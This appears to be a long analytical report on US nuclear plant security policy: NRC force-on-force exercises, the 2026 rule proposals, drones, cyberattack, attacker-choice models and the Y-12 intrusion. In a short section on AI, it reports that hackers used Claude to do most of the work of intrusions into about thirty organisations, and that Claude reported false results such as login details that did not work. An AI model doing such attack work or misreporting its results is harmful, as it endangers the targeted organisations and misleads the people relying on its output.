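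At the first site, the auditors saw officers in two of the exercises leave their outside posts and move indoors once they had accounted for as many attackers as the profile contains. The posts they left covered a breach that the attackers had made in the perimeter of the protected area. Their deduction was reasonable in an exercise, where the rules allow no more attackers, but in a real attack the guards would not know how many people were coming. The NRC had chosen the number as a requirement for the defence, and these officers treated it as a fact about the enemy.

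An exercise could give some indirect evidence about stronger attackers if it recorded how easily the guards won. A force that wins at the fence with most of its people unhurt has more capacity left than one that wins with its last two officers at the pump-room door. The "marginal" grade identifies one kind of near miss, but "effective" covers both easy wins and narrow ones.

### Testing above the profile

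The NRC once had a direct way to test defenses against attackers stronger than the design basis threat. Its officials told GAO that the commissioners had recently approved an option to use such attackers in exercises. The option was voluntary and open to licensees that had clearly won the first two of their three mock attacks.

It is unclear whether any licensee took up the option. Neither the NRC's 2026 background paper on the programme nor its latest report to Congress mentions it. Licensees had little reason to volunteer, since they could only learn of weaknesses they had no duty to fix but might then feel pressure to spend money on. The option also seems to have been designed for the third exercise, which the NRC dropped in about 2014.

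The NRC staff are now moving in the opposite direction. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), their paper to the commissioners dated 3 February, describes a scoring system that would limit how many features of the profile one scenario may use. The industry is developing the system, modeled on one the Department of Energy uses, and the staff will evaluate it before adopting it. They also plan to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, and to use other inspections to look for weaknesses to those tactics.

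The staff argued that a scenario which includes everything at once is artificial, and that intelligence should direct the exercise to the most probable features. That is sensible if the aim is a realistic fight, but the licensee's duty covers the whole profile, and a win against part of it is weaker evidence that the plant meets that duty. The staff conceded only that the change could create a "perception" that exercises do not test the full threat. With a cap in place, that perception would be correct for any single exercise, and from 2026 each inspection includes only one NRC-led exercise.

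### The decision of April 2026

In the same paper, the staff proposed to keep NRC-led exercises and hold two in each three-year inspection, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. In exchange, they would drop the separate visit to watch an exercise run by the licensee. They also wanted to let licensees write the scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and to stop grading exercises as effective or ineffective. A May 2025 executive order had directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. Together with related changes, the plan would have cut security inspection hours by about half.

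NEI had asked for more in July 2025, when it recommended that the NRC stop leading exercises at operating plants and leave them to the licensees.

In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum dated 2 April and made public the next day, the commissioners largely gave NEI what it wanted. For the current three-year cycle, they kept one NRC-led exercise and one inspection of a licensee's own exercise, and they accepted the new approach to scenarios and grading. After the cycle, the NRC "should transition to observing a single licensee-conducted exercise". The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

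Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) described this as phasing out NRC-led drills by 2028. But the current cycle covers 2026 to 2028, so the NRC will keep leading exercises through 2028 and hand them over after that.

The NRC said that the change "reflects the strong safety and security already in place at U.S. nuclear plants", as quoted in Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency led commando drills at plants*. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had told reporters who asked about reduced security oversight that the plants were among the "most hardened" industrial facilities in the country and "probably not the most attractive target", according to E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*. The staff favored changing the grades because they thought that the labels had fostered a "win or lose"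 mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that time-outs and simulations could distort the result anyway.

These reasons support the new grading better than they support the handover. Part of the evidence that the plants are hardened comes from exercises the NRC led. The staff's background paper also reports that the number of weaknesses has fallen, but that exercises still reveal some that inspectors could not readily see in security plans, even at plants inspected several times. The paper's list of advantages and drawbacks covers the staff's own proposal and does not assess ending NRC-led exercises.

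Lyman objects mainly to the loss of independence. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, he said the vote would replace the programme with "a stage-managed event—akin to a professional wrestling match", which the NRC could only watch. He thinks this creates conflicts of interest that the 2005 Act forbids.

The staff's account gives him considerable support. They list three current safeguards against conflicts of interest in NRC-led exercises: a mock force independent of the plant, standardised laser equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios written by the NRC. They add that none of these applies when the NRC observes a licensee's exercise. The memorandum tells the staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's equipment and mock forces, but it does not say what should replace them.

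The present tests are not fully independent, however, because the industry already supplies the attackers. NEI manages one of the two mock forces, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both, and the handover would remove most of the outside control over the attackers.

According to Habertürk, the NRC replied that conflicts of interest would matter much less once exercises moved from pass or fail to training. This is partly right, because a plant that isn't being graded has less reason to arrange a flattering result. But a licensee that designs its own test still has a reason not to search hard for weaknesses, because fixing them can cost much more than a poor grade. A Green finding costs a licensee little, while the site that GAO visited spent $37 million fixing its weaknesses.

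It is unsettled whether the new arrangement satisfies the law. In the passage the staff quote, the Act requires the Commission to "conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. The passage doesn't specify who must run the exercises, so the NRC can argue that watching and assessing them is enough. Either way, the NRC must still mitigate conflicts of interest and will have to show how it does so without the three safeguards.

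The commissioners also told the agency to adjust its oversight promptly if it sees significant declines in licensees' performance. But the NRC will have fewer figures for detecting such declines. Once it stops rating exercises effective or ineffective, its annual report to Congress will no longer contain formal outcomes, so there will be no yearly count of failures.

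## Keeping the profile current: cyberattack, drones and the 2026 proposal

A mock attack tests guards only against the means of attack in the profile. When a new means becomes practical, the NRC has to decide whether to add it. It added cyberattack but not small drones. In June 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its security rules. The revision would greatly change what licensees must do about the attacker in the profile but apparently would not change the profile itself.

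### A rule for computers

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and disabled a display of safety readings for almost five hours. The worm was spreading across the internet by itself and had not been aimed at the plant. The reactor had been out of service for months, and the operators had older instruments to fall back on.

The NRC had covered cyberattack in its orders and in the 2007 rule, and in March 2009 it issued a separate regulation on it, section 73.54. This time the NRC acted before the best-known case became public. Stuxnet, the program that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran by tampering with their controls, was revealed in 2010.

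Section 73.54 requires a licensee to protect its computers and networks against cyberattacks up to and including the design basis threat. It covers the systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and any supporting system whose failure would harm those functions. The licensee works out which digital equipment needs protection and then has to

- build layers of defence that let it detect an attack, respond and recover,
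- keep the protected functions working and limit the damage if an attack gets through,
- train employees and contractors, and check every modification for new weaknesses before making it,
- describe all this in a written plan, including how it will repair affected systems.

*Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026) leaves the duties much the same and reports that every operating plant has fully carried out its plan.

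The public text does not specify how skilled the cyberattacker is. An operator can match guards to a number of armed attackers, but hacking ability cannot be counted in the same way, and a flaw in a program can stay unknown until someone uses it. The rule reduces this difficulty by focusing on functions, since a pump has to keep running no matter who has broken into the network. The NRC's test of what a private company can reasonably do is also less restrictive here, because a company can lawfully isolate a control network.

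There is little public evidence of how well the rule works. No licensee has ever used a separate section, 73.77, which requires plants to notify the NRC of certain cyberattacks, but licensees have reported incidents through the ordinary channels for safety and security events. The NRC proposes to make those channels the only ones. It would also cut about 19 per cent of the controls in its cybersecurity guidance, because it thinks plants should concentrate on safety and security instead of general computer hygiene.

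### Drones

Small drones became cheap and easy to fly in the early 2010s. In the autumn of 2014 unidentified drones flew over more than a dozen French nuclear sites. By 2017 the Islamic State group was dropping small explosives from hobby drones in the war in Iraq.

In late 2019 the NRC announced its conclusion that nuclear power plants and Category I fuel plants had no significant weaknesses that attackers could exploit with commercially available drones to cause radiological sabotage or steal material. Drones could also photograph a site, but the agency said the profile already allowed for that, because the attackers it describes have inside information. The NRC therefore did not require plants to defend against drones.

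The NRC decided that drones would do too little damage to matter, whereas the argument about airliners concerned who should stop them. The finding about drones depends on which ones were on sale at the time of the analysis, and commercial drones, such as those used in farming, can now carry much heavier loads. The NRC has not published the analysis in a form that lets outsiders judge how much margin it left.

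The NRC's log of suspicious incidents contains at least eleven reports of drones at nuclear plants from June 2025 to March 2026. Seven came from four plants in Illinois, one of which, Clinton, reported drones three times in a week. In at least five of the eleven cases, a drone flew over the protected area. At Byron, guards first saw a drone shortly after 11 p.m. on 24 March 2026, and drone activity continued for more than two hours.

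These sightings are hard to interpret, and no one seems to have identified a pilot. In nine of the reports the drones carried lights, which suggests that their pilots were not trying to hide. Some sightings may be mistakes. At Three Mile Island in February 2026, a contractor reported a drone that neither the guards nor the state police could find. The log generally lists the cases as closed and unresolved, but a note under the same entries marks them as open pending review.

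### Who may stop a drone

In nearly all these cases the guards watched the drones, then called the police, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace. One evening in September 2025, staff at the Braidwood plant called the FAA and got no answer. No entry describes anyone bringing a drone down.

A power company's guards generally have no legal authority to disable a drone. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and jamming its radio link breaks communications law. Congress has made exceptions for some federal departments. The Department of Energy may disable drones over certain sites that hold government-owned nuclear material, and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have had similar powers since 2018. In December 2025 Congress extended some of this authority to state and local police who complete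 federal training, so police near a power plant may eventually be able to act against a drone if they arrive before it leaves.

The law explains why the NRC doesn't require guards to shoot at drones. But licensees may still put up screens, cover equipment or install sensors, since none of these interferes with a drone. The NRC's case against requiring such measures therefore rests entirely on its finding about the damage drones could cause.

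Lyman groups drones with jets as air threats that the NRC has never required plants to defend against. He criticised the 2019 decision at the time as inconsistent with the Department of Energy's policy, and argued that a drone could assist attackers on the ground even if it could not damage a reactor by itself. The second point is more important, because a finding that a drone alone cannot cause sabotage doesn't establish how much it would add to the armed group already in the profile. The public summary of the NRC's finding does not show whether its analysts tested that combination.

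He also recalls that al Qaeda's planners considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they wrongly thought its airspace would be protected. Repeated public reports of drones flying over plants unhindered could weaken such a belief.

The war in Ukraine has added evidence about larger drones. On 14 February 2025, a drone carrying an explosive warhead hit the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl and started a fire. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Radiation levels outside stayed normal, but in December the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the shelter could no longer confine radioactive material as designed. The strike doesn't refute the NRC's finding, because the drone was a military one and the shelter is much lighter than the concrete containment around an American reactor. Under the NRC's screening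 factors, the strike would also carry less weight because it happened in a war.

### AI help for attackers

Artificial intelligence could assist an attack on a nuclear site in several ways, some of which affect the profile more than others. AI does little to change how much a person can carry or how many people a group can gather without detection. It could help attackers understand a plant, but the sabotage profile already includes that knowledge. In theory, such help would bring a weaker group up to the level of the profile without taking a strong one beyond it, so more groups might be capable of an attack at that level. The profile would not reflect this increase, because it does not account for how often attackers will try.

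The case for revising the profile is strongest for cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. By its estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Claude also reported false results, such as obtaining login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output. Newer models are better at such tasks.

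Anthropic's list of targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but no nuclear plants. Success against an office network is weak evidence that an attack would work on a reactor's control systems, which plants keep separate from the internet and which still include a good deal of analogue equipment. But the NRC seems to assume that non-state groups lack the skills of a state's hackers, and a small group that could rent those skills through AI would undermine that assumption. The NRC's 2026 proposal refers to the "design basis threat's focus on threats posed by non-state actors". If AI narrows the gap between states and everyone else, limiting the threat to non-state actors rules out fewer kinds of attack than it used to.

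The remark about non-state actors is part of an argument for loosening the rules on Safeguards Information, the category that covers much of the detail about the profile and the plants' defences. People may now process this information only on computers cut off from wider networks. Under the proposal they could view it over a network if the server stays in a locked security container and meets federal standards for sensitive unclassified information. The NRC says the old restriction is a burden, especially on companies designing new reactors, and that cybersecurity has matured since it wrote the rule. The looser rule is reasonable if the concern is ordinary thieves, but foreign intelligence services also want such files, whether or not the profile covers an attack by their governments.

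The NRC usually relies on past attacks as evidence, but for AI that evidence will probably come late, because the first clear case of an AI-assisted attack on a plant would occur after the capability had spread. Whether NRC staff have already acted on evidence of attackers' plans or training is secret.

### The June 2026 proposal and the attacker

On 23 June 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite much of part 73, its rules on physical protection. The executive order of May 2025 had directed the agency to make security rules "responsive to credible risks". Chairman Nieh said in the NRC's announcement (2026) that the existing rules had "reflected the threats and technologies of the past".

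Despite that complaint, the NRC's explanation of the proposal mentions no change to the attacker in section 73.1, and the new texts on cybersecurity and power reactors still refer to the design basis threat "as stated in § 73.1". The proposal addresses drones in the rules on reporting suspicious activity, where it would replace the word "aircraft" with a phrase that covers aviation with or without a crew.

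The proposal changes which licensees have to meet the profile, and what counts as meeting it. Besides replacing "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" and dropping the minimum of ten armed responders, the NRC would make these changes:

| Subject | Rule now | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of a reactor's security | Prevent significant core damage and sabotage of used fuel | Prevent a release above set radiation doses |
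| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Full mock attacks run by the licensee | Each member of a shift takes part every year | Each member takes part once in three years; the plant still holds at least one a year |
| Armed response | The plant's own responders | Police or another outside force may do part of the job or, with the Commission's approval, all of it |
| Used fuel stored under a reactor's general licence, away from an operating reactor | Sabotage profile applies | Licensee may choose rules without the profile |
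| Review of the security programme | At least every 24 months | As often as the risk warrants |

The NRC justifies the reduced training by citing the operating plants' mature programmes and consistent results. The agency will also stop leading the mock attacks after the current inspection cycle, so it will have less evidence of its own about whether those results continue. For stored fuel, it argues that dry casks are robust and that a store without a working reactor presents much less risk.

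### From core damage to a radiation dose

The new aim refers to dose limits that engineers already use to assess reactor designs. A person at the edge of the area the operator controls must not receive more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in any two hours. The same limit applies farther out for the time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The safety regulations state that this figure is a reference for judging designs and does not mean that such a dose to the public is acceptable.

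In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, about half of the reactor's core melted, but the containment held nearly all the radioactive material. The NRC estimated that nobody at the site boundary could have received more than about 0.1 rem. The proposed limit of 25 rem is 250 times that dose. If attackers caused the same damage and release, the plant's defence would fail under the present rule but succeed under the proposed one.

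The Union of Concerned Scientists objects most strongly to this. Lyman called it "the height of irresponsibility" to accept that terrorists might cause something worse than Three Mile Island. He is right about the threshold, but in practice a licensee that wanted to stop guarding against core damage would have to show that the attackers could not also defeat the containment, which is difficult for a large reactor. The NRC expects existing plants to comply by continuing to prevent core damage. It has also asked the public how the change would affect those plants, so it seems unsure of the effect.

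The NRC proposed the change because some new designs have no core in the usual sense. It could meet Lyman's objection and still accommodate those designs by keeping the old aim for large water-cooled reactors and using the dose only for the new designs.

### Advanced reactors without a guard force

The dose limit serves mainly to define "achievable target sets", those that the attackers in the profile could disable and so cause a release above the limit. A licensee that finds it has no such set, even without counting on operators, guards or alarms, would be exempt from the rest of the main reactor security rule. It would still have to protect its computers, check the people it lets in and guard its fuel against theft. If its finding depends on operators, guards or alarms, it would need a security programme that makes sure they work.

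This is meant mainly for small designs that hold less radioactive material or cool themselves without pumps. The NRC notes that existing reactors were built without security in mind, so guards had to make up for the layout. Designers of new reactors can put vital equipment underground or behind thick walls, and the proposal would require applicants to consider safety and security together from the beginning. New applicants could also choose another set of rules, section 73.100, which the NRC wrote for the advanced reactor framework it published in March 2026.

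An armed force is a waste of money at a reactor that cannot release a dangerous dose whatever attackers do, but the analysis considers only the attackers in the profile. The profile now determines how strong a guard force must be, and for some plants it would in future also determine whether one is required. A capability missing from the profile, such as a drone, would not be considered in deciding whether a plant is exempt. If later intelligence led the NRC to enlarge the profile, an exempt plant might need guards, alarms and barriers it had never had. Omissions from the profile would therefore have greater consequences than they do now.

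The NRC proposed relaxed rules for all companies, based on the present fleet's experience. It also asked whether those rules should apply to new companies, which have no such experience.

### Relying on the police

Lyman also objects to replacing plant guards with local police, who have other duties, may arrive late, and in his view lack the resources and training for such an attack. The NRC's conditions address part of this objection. The plant's barriers must delay the attackers long enough for the police to arrive, the licensee must offer the police information and training, and there must be a plan for times when they are unavailable. The police would also have to take part in the plant's performance tests, whereas in current exercises the guards only simulate calling them.

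The training and qualification rules for plant responders would not apply to police officers, yet the licensee would be responsible for the performance of people it can neither hire nor command. A remote site with one small police department could hardly meet the conditions, so the proposal's effect would depend on how strictly the commissioners judged applications. A plant would need their approval to rely entirely on outside responders, but not to rely on them in part.

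### Fuel enriched above the usual level

The NRC would tighten protection for some high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the 5 to 20 per cent enriched fuel that many advanced reactors need. Anyone holding 10 kilograms or more of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 10 per cent or above falls into Category II, one step below the category for material that could be used directly in a weapon.

The security rules for Category II nuclear material date from 1979. After September 2001, studies found weaknesses that those rules did not address, and the NRC ordered more protection for fuel plants in Categories I and III. Only research and test reactors held Category II amounts, so the agency relied on letters recording the extra measures their operators had agreed to and never wrote general requirements. This gap matters now because companies are planning to handle Category II material commercially.

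Under the proposal a holder would have to detect a theft promptly, delay anyone trying to remove material in bulk, and maintain several layers of protection suited to the site. The Commission could add or remove measures for a particular facility. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed this part and said the NRC had recognised HALEU as more dangerous than the agency previously assumed.

The new Category II requirements would not cover HALEU enriched to less than 10 per cent, which falls into Category III. The proposed text also seems to set goals for detection and delay without extending the theft profile to holders of Category II material. Inspectors could then check that barriers delay thieves, but they would have no standard attacker against whom to measure the delay.

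### Costs and objections

The NRC estimates that the whole package, including changes to drug testing and working hours, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, nearly all of it for the industry. Lyman says its clear objective is to let owners cut spending on security. Saving money is certainly one of its stated aims, but the estimate is smaller than his description suggests. At the lower figure the saving is about $45 million a year. Spread over some 55 plants, that is

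$45 million ÷ 55 ≈ $0.8 million per plant per year.

Staffing one guard post around the clock takes nearly five people working 36 hours a week each. Assuming each person costs $120,000 a year, the post costs about $560,000. The predicted saving would pay for fewer than two posts at each plant, even if none of it came from drug testing. Either the NRC expects most owners to keep their guards, or its estimate leaves out much of what they could cut by using the new options.

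The industry had sought parts of the package. The NRC says several changes, particularly to the reporting of security events, respond to concerns and exemption requests that followed a 2023 rule on weapons and notifications. It also has a sound argument for replacing detailed instructions with required results. Present rules specify how brightly a site must be lit, for example, but modern cameras work in the dark, so a plant that reliably detects intruders without floodlights shouldn't be required to have them.

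The public had little time to examine the proposed rule. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) noted that it ran to 253 pages with a thirty-day comment period, and that the NRC was issuing rules so fast that it was difficult to keep track of them. Two of the fifteen draft guides, including the one on physical protection at power reactors, contained Safeguards Information. The NRC decided that the public could make informed comments without them.

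The Union of Concerned Scientists also complained that the NRC had recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, created after the September 2001 attacks. The office had housed the analysts who review intelligence and recommend changes to the profile. They may do the same work elsewhere in the agency, but the office was abolished just as the NRC was proposing to rely more on their judgement.

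### The deadline

Comments closed on 27 July 2026. The executive order had given the NRC eighteen months, until 23 November 2026, to finish revising its regulations, and the agency issued other final rules as the deadline approached. On 22 October it completed a rule on test data from reactors demonstrated for the Departments of Energy and War (Patel, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, 2026). On 3 November it issued another, on contested licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

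The NRC does not appear to have issued a final security rule by late November, and the final version could still differ from the proposal. In its final rule on hearings, for instance, the agency dropped a proposed limit on representation by people who are not lawyers. It proposed that the security changes take effect 30 days after publication of a final rule, with compliance due after 180 days. Until then, the present rules stay in force.

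## Does a fixed profile leave other threats unassessed? The argument and the replies

If the NRC adopts its 2026 proposal, gaps in the profile will matter more than they do now. The argument that a fixed profile leads people to neglect everything outside it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Money, inspections and tests follow the profile.
2. Nobody therefore tests the defences against attacks outside it.
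3. The NRC left some of those attacks out because of cost, or because it thought stopping them was someone else's duty, and not only because they were unlikely.
4. A capable attacker will choose an attack that the defenders did not prepare for.
5. So a plant can pass its tests and still face a high risk.

One objection is that the NRC leaves out only attacks too unlikely to matter. Premises 3 and 4 each provide a reply. If cost shaped the exclusions (premise 3), some likely attacks may be among them. If attackers look for gaps (premise 4), an attack that was unlikely when the NRC left it out may become likely because it was left out.

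### Spending, tests and exclusions

Spending figures support the claim that the profile determines where money is spent. The cost of securing the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites rose from $550 million in 2002 to about $930 million in 2010, according to the press release *Risk-based approaches to security at DOE nuclear weapons facilities* (2011). In those years the department replaced its own attacker profile and then revised it twice. But some spending has other causes. GAO found a power plant that had installed electronic intrusion detection on its outer perimeter although no rule required it, and NRC orders limited guards' working hours regardless of which attacker the plant had to defeat.

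The best evidence that tests neglect other attacks comes from a committee of the National Research Council, an advisory body separate from the NRC. *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the committee's report on a study ordered by Congress, named three key shortcomings in security methods at the nuclear weapons sites. One was the set of attack scenarios the sites used to design, update and test their defences. The committee wanted the sites to consider a "comprehensive and plausible range" of capabilities, strategies and tactics. Its findings were about weapons sites, so they apply to power reactors only by analogy.

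However, government agencies do study attacks outside the profile. In 2003 the commissioners told their staff to keep reporting on capabilities left out of it. By December 2005 the Department of Homeland Security had also finished 14 reviews of nuclear plants, which dealt mainly with security beyond the licensee's fence. These threats are better described as untested than unassessed, because neither kind of study includes a drill in which guards fight a mock attacker who has a weapon from outside the profile.

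The commissioners removed two weapons that their staff considered plausible, which supports the claim about cost and duty. The claim doesn't hold for every exclusion, since the staff left out entry by air for lack of past examples. The more interesting objection is that cost should count. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who weighs expected losses against the cost of preventing them. The defender's best choice is sometimes to leave a target unprotected, even if an attack on it would certainly succeed.

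This is a good defence of the NRC against the charge that it should have ignored what plants can afford. But a passed test still doesn't show that the risk is low, because a threat the commissioners left out as too expensive to defend against may be just as likely as one they kept.

### Attackers who choose

Bier's model also explains why attackers might choose an attack that the profile leaves out. A defender divides resources between two targets. An attacker who can see how they were divided picks the target with the larger *a* × *p*, where *p* is the chance that an attack on it succeeds and *a* is what success there is worth to the attacker. The defender can only guess at *a*. Protecting one target better lowers its *p*, which makes an attack on the other more likely. Bier notes that the two targets can also represent two kinds of attack on the same place, such as one inside a plant's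 profile and one outside it.

Take an invented plant where an attack inside the profile succeeds with probability 0.3 and one outside it with probability 0.5. New defences cut the 0.3 to 0.05 and leave the 0.5 alone. If *q* is the chance that the attacker goes outside the profile, the overall chance of a successful attack is

*q* × 0.5 + (1 − *q*) × *p*,

where *p* is 0.3 before the new defences and 0.05 after them.

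| Attacker | *q* | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a route at random | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.275 |
| Picks the weakly defended route 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.365 |
| Always picks the weakly defended route | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Mock attackers who must stay inside the profile would now win one time in twenty instead of three times in ten, whichever row is true. The plant's test results would therefore improve by the same amount whether it had become much safer or no safer.

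It could even have become less safe. The table assumes that attackers do not change their choices after the upgrade, but suppose they chose at random before it and then noticed it. If more than about 78 per cent of them now go outside the profile, an attack's overall chance of success rises above the original 0.40. Bier calls a target "too secure" when its protection shifts too much risk to another target in this way.

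The example also assumes that both attacks would do equal harm. If the attack outside the profile did a tenth of the damage, its expected harm would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of a full attack, the same as for the newly defended route. Leaving it out of the profile could then be sensible. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks might indicate a successful defence.

Attackers can find a gap by research as well as by watching the defender. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a terrorist with two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of working and plan B has 60 per cent, and both sides know this. The obvious course is to put the whole defence budget into stopping B. But suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work, and falls back on A if it won't. The chance of a successful attack is then

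0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

In their example, a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. Concentrating the budget on B saves 900,000 of them if the attacker uses B and none if the attacker uses A, while splitting it saves 800,000 either way. On average, concentrating saves 540,000 lives and splitting saves 576,000. Brown and Cox conclude that a defender should hedge against what the attacker may have learned, instead of concentrating on the attack that looks best given what the defender knows.

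They give another example that bears on the NRC's practice of judging a capability partly by how often attackers have used it. In an imaginary set of records, method A succeeded in 46 per cent of attacks and method B in only 11 per cent, so A looks like the greater threat. But the best-trained attackers had nearly always used A, which worked for them half the time, while B worked ten of the eleven times they tried it. Ordinary attackers also did better with B, succeeding 10 per cent of the time against 5 per cent with A. A defender who relied on the totals and guarded against A would push both groups towards B, which works better for each of them. If terrorists have rarely used a weapon successfully, that may partly reflect who tried it.

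A similar problem affects the formula that analysts commonly use, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where "threat" means the probability of an attack. *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 articles and reports, found the literature organised around those three quantities. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that analysts should not assign a probability directly to what an intelligent opponent will do. He preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence. An analyst who took *q* = 0.5 from past attacks on the invented plant would credit the new defences with a reduction of 0.125 that might not exist.

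However, many attackers have little choice of method. A group may know only one or lack the people for another. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, describe the assumption that terrorists are always strategic as limiting. The 70 per cent row in the table crudely represents an attacker who is only partly strategic.

Better defences can also deter attackers completely. When Bier adds a cost of attacking to her model, the attacker strikes only if *a* × *p* exceeds that cost. If a group can manage only the attack inside the profile, its chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.05, and it may well give up. So only some attackers will look for the gap, but they are presumably the most capable ones.

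### Why nobody can say how large the gap is

Congress had asked whether the weapons sites should use probabilistic risk assessment, a method used in reactor safety for listing the ways a system can fail and estimating how likely each is. The committee advised against using it "at this time" to design security. It found no comprehensive analytical basis for listing the strategies a creative and deliberate adversary might use, or for assigning them probabilities.

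Neither the NRC nor its critics can calculate whether the attacks left out of the design basis threat add a little risk or a lot, because the value set at 0.5 in the invented example has not been measured at any real plant.

The committee still thought structured analysis was useful. It recommended that sites track what information an adversary could obtain about them, look at the site from the adversary's point of view, and add "creative scenario generation" to their existing assessments. It also wrote that no risk method can determine how much the security programme should cost, and that the government had to decide how much risk to accept.

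### What defenders of a fixed profile can reply

Fences, alarms and armed guards also work against attacks that nobody listed. Suppose the new defences at the invented plant also cut the chance of success on the outside route from 0.5 to 0.35. The attacker who always picks the weakly defended route would then succeed 35 per cent of the time instead of 50, even though the defences were built for a different threat. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, study how to divide money between strengthening particular targets and this broader kind of protection. The overlap between the two routes is probably large at a nuclear plant, where most attackers on the ground have to cross the same space, but tests that stay inside the profile can't measure it.

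Mitigation measures have a similar advantage, since a portable pump cools the fuel regardless of what disabled the main one. Brown and Cox favour this sort of spending. They think the government should calculate which investments would best help infrastructure keep working or recover, instead of guessing where the risk is greatest. Mitigation does much less for a site where theft is the main concern, because it cannot recover stolen uranium.

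Another reply is that analysts keep watching for threats outside the profile and can recommend adding them. They can, but additions are slow, as they were after September 2001. The analysts may also lack information the attackers have. Answering critics of their paper, Brown and Cox wrote that asking intelligence analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may then be "worse than useless."

Secrecy might keep attackers from aiming at the gap. An attacker who can't tell which route is weaker resembles the random attacker in the table, against whom the new defences work well. In Bier's model, however, the defender does better by announcing its defences, because visible protection steers attackers away from the most valuable targets. She accepts that secrecy sometimes makes sense, for instance about which flights have air marshals, since the government can't put them on every flight.

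The NRC keeps only the details of the profile secret. This makes it harder for an attacker to learn how large a truck bomb the barriers can withstand, but it doesn't hide that aircraft are left out, which anyone can see by reading section 73.1.

The last reply is that a profile without limits could not be tested or paid for. Bier's results support this. She finds that protecting every target is hopeless when there are very many and attackers might choose any of them, and she advises defending the few most attractive or making attacks costlier to mount. She also finds that separate defenders tend to overspend, because each counts an attacker's move to a neighbour as a gain. A much larger nuclear profile might send some attackers to chemical plants instead, and the NRC has no duty to count that as a loss.

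This seems right about what a licensee must defeat. But examiners needn't test only those threats. The voluntary exercises GAO described would have tested defenses against threats above the profile without changing the licensee's duty. The National Research Council's "broader suite" of scenarios would also be finite, so someone could estimate its cost.

### Three protesters at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. Early on 28 July 2012, three antiwar activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun (Liang, 2012, *Security Snafu*), cut through three fences there and defaced the outside of the building that holds highly enriched uranium. The guards did not see them until they had passed the last fence. The site was spending about $150 million on security that year, and its attacker profile described a far more capable threat than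 three protesters with hand tools.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) attributed the breach to "multiple system failures on several levels". Alarms went off, but the guards responded slowly and badly. Some took the noise for maintenance work. Important equipment was out of order, and the repair backlog had grown because the maintenance staff were also installing an $85 million security upgrade.

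Before the break-in, officials had rated Y-12 one of the better performers in the weapons complex. Those ratings drew on quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. A review in May 2012 had found a high probability that the site would detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but noted that the review covered only the alarm system.

Y-12 had good ratings and a serious weakness at the same time, which fits the argument's conclusion, but the limits of the profile had little to do with it. Nobody had excluded trespassers because of cost, and the three intruders did not need to find a capability the defenders had left out. An intruder on foot cutting fences is well within the profile. The failures were in repair, communication and supervision, and a profile twice as large would not have improved any of them.

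The case counts more against the reply about general defences, because fences, alarms and guards are supposed to stop everyone, and here they failed against very weak intruders. Perhaps guards who train for a violent assault are slow to recognise people who don't behave like attackers, though the inspector general did not say so. The protesters never got inside the building, so the break-in doesn't show that thieves could have reached the uranium.

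Later events also gave reason to doubt the tests. The department sent inspectors to examine the guards, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) confirmed that someone had compromised the written test and its answers. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes a later audit, which found that the site had spent more than $50 million on its physical security system without a comprehensive way to integrate and manage it. The reliance on contractors' own reports is a concern for power reactors, because the NRC plans to observe licensees' exercises after 2028 instead of leading its own.

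### What would refute the argument

It is hard to deny the conclusion that a plant can pass its tests and still face a high risk, but it doesn't follow that any actual plant does. An attack that nobody has tested may still fail because of thick walls, alert guards and spare pumps. To show that a plant is undefended against an untested attack, a critic needs evidence about that attack and that plant, most of which is secret.

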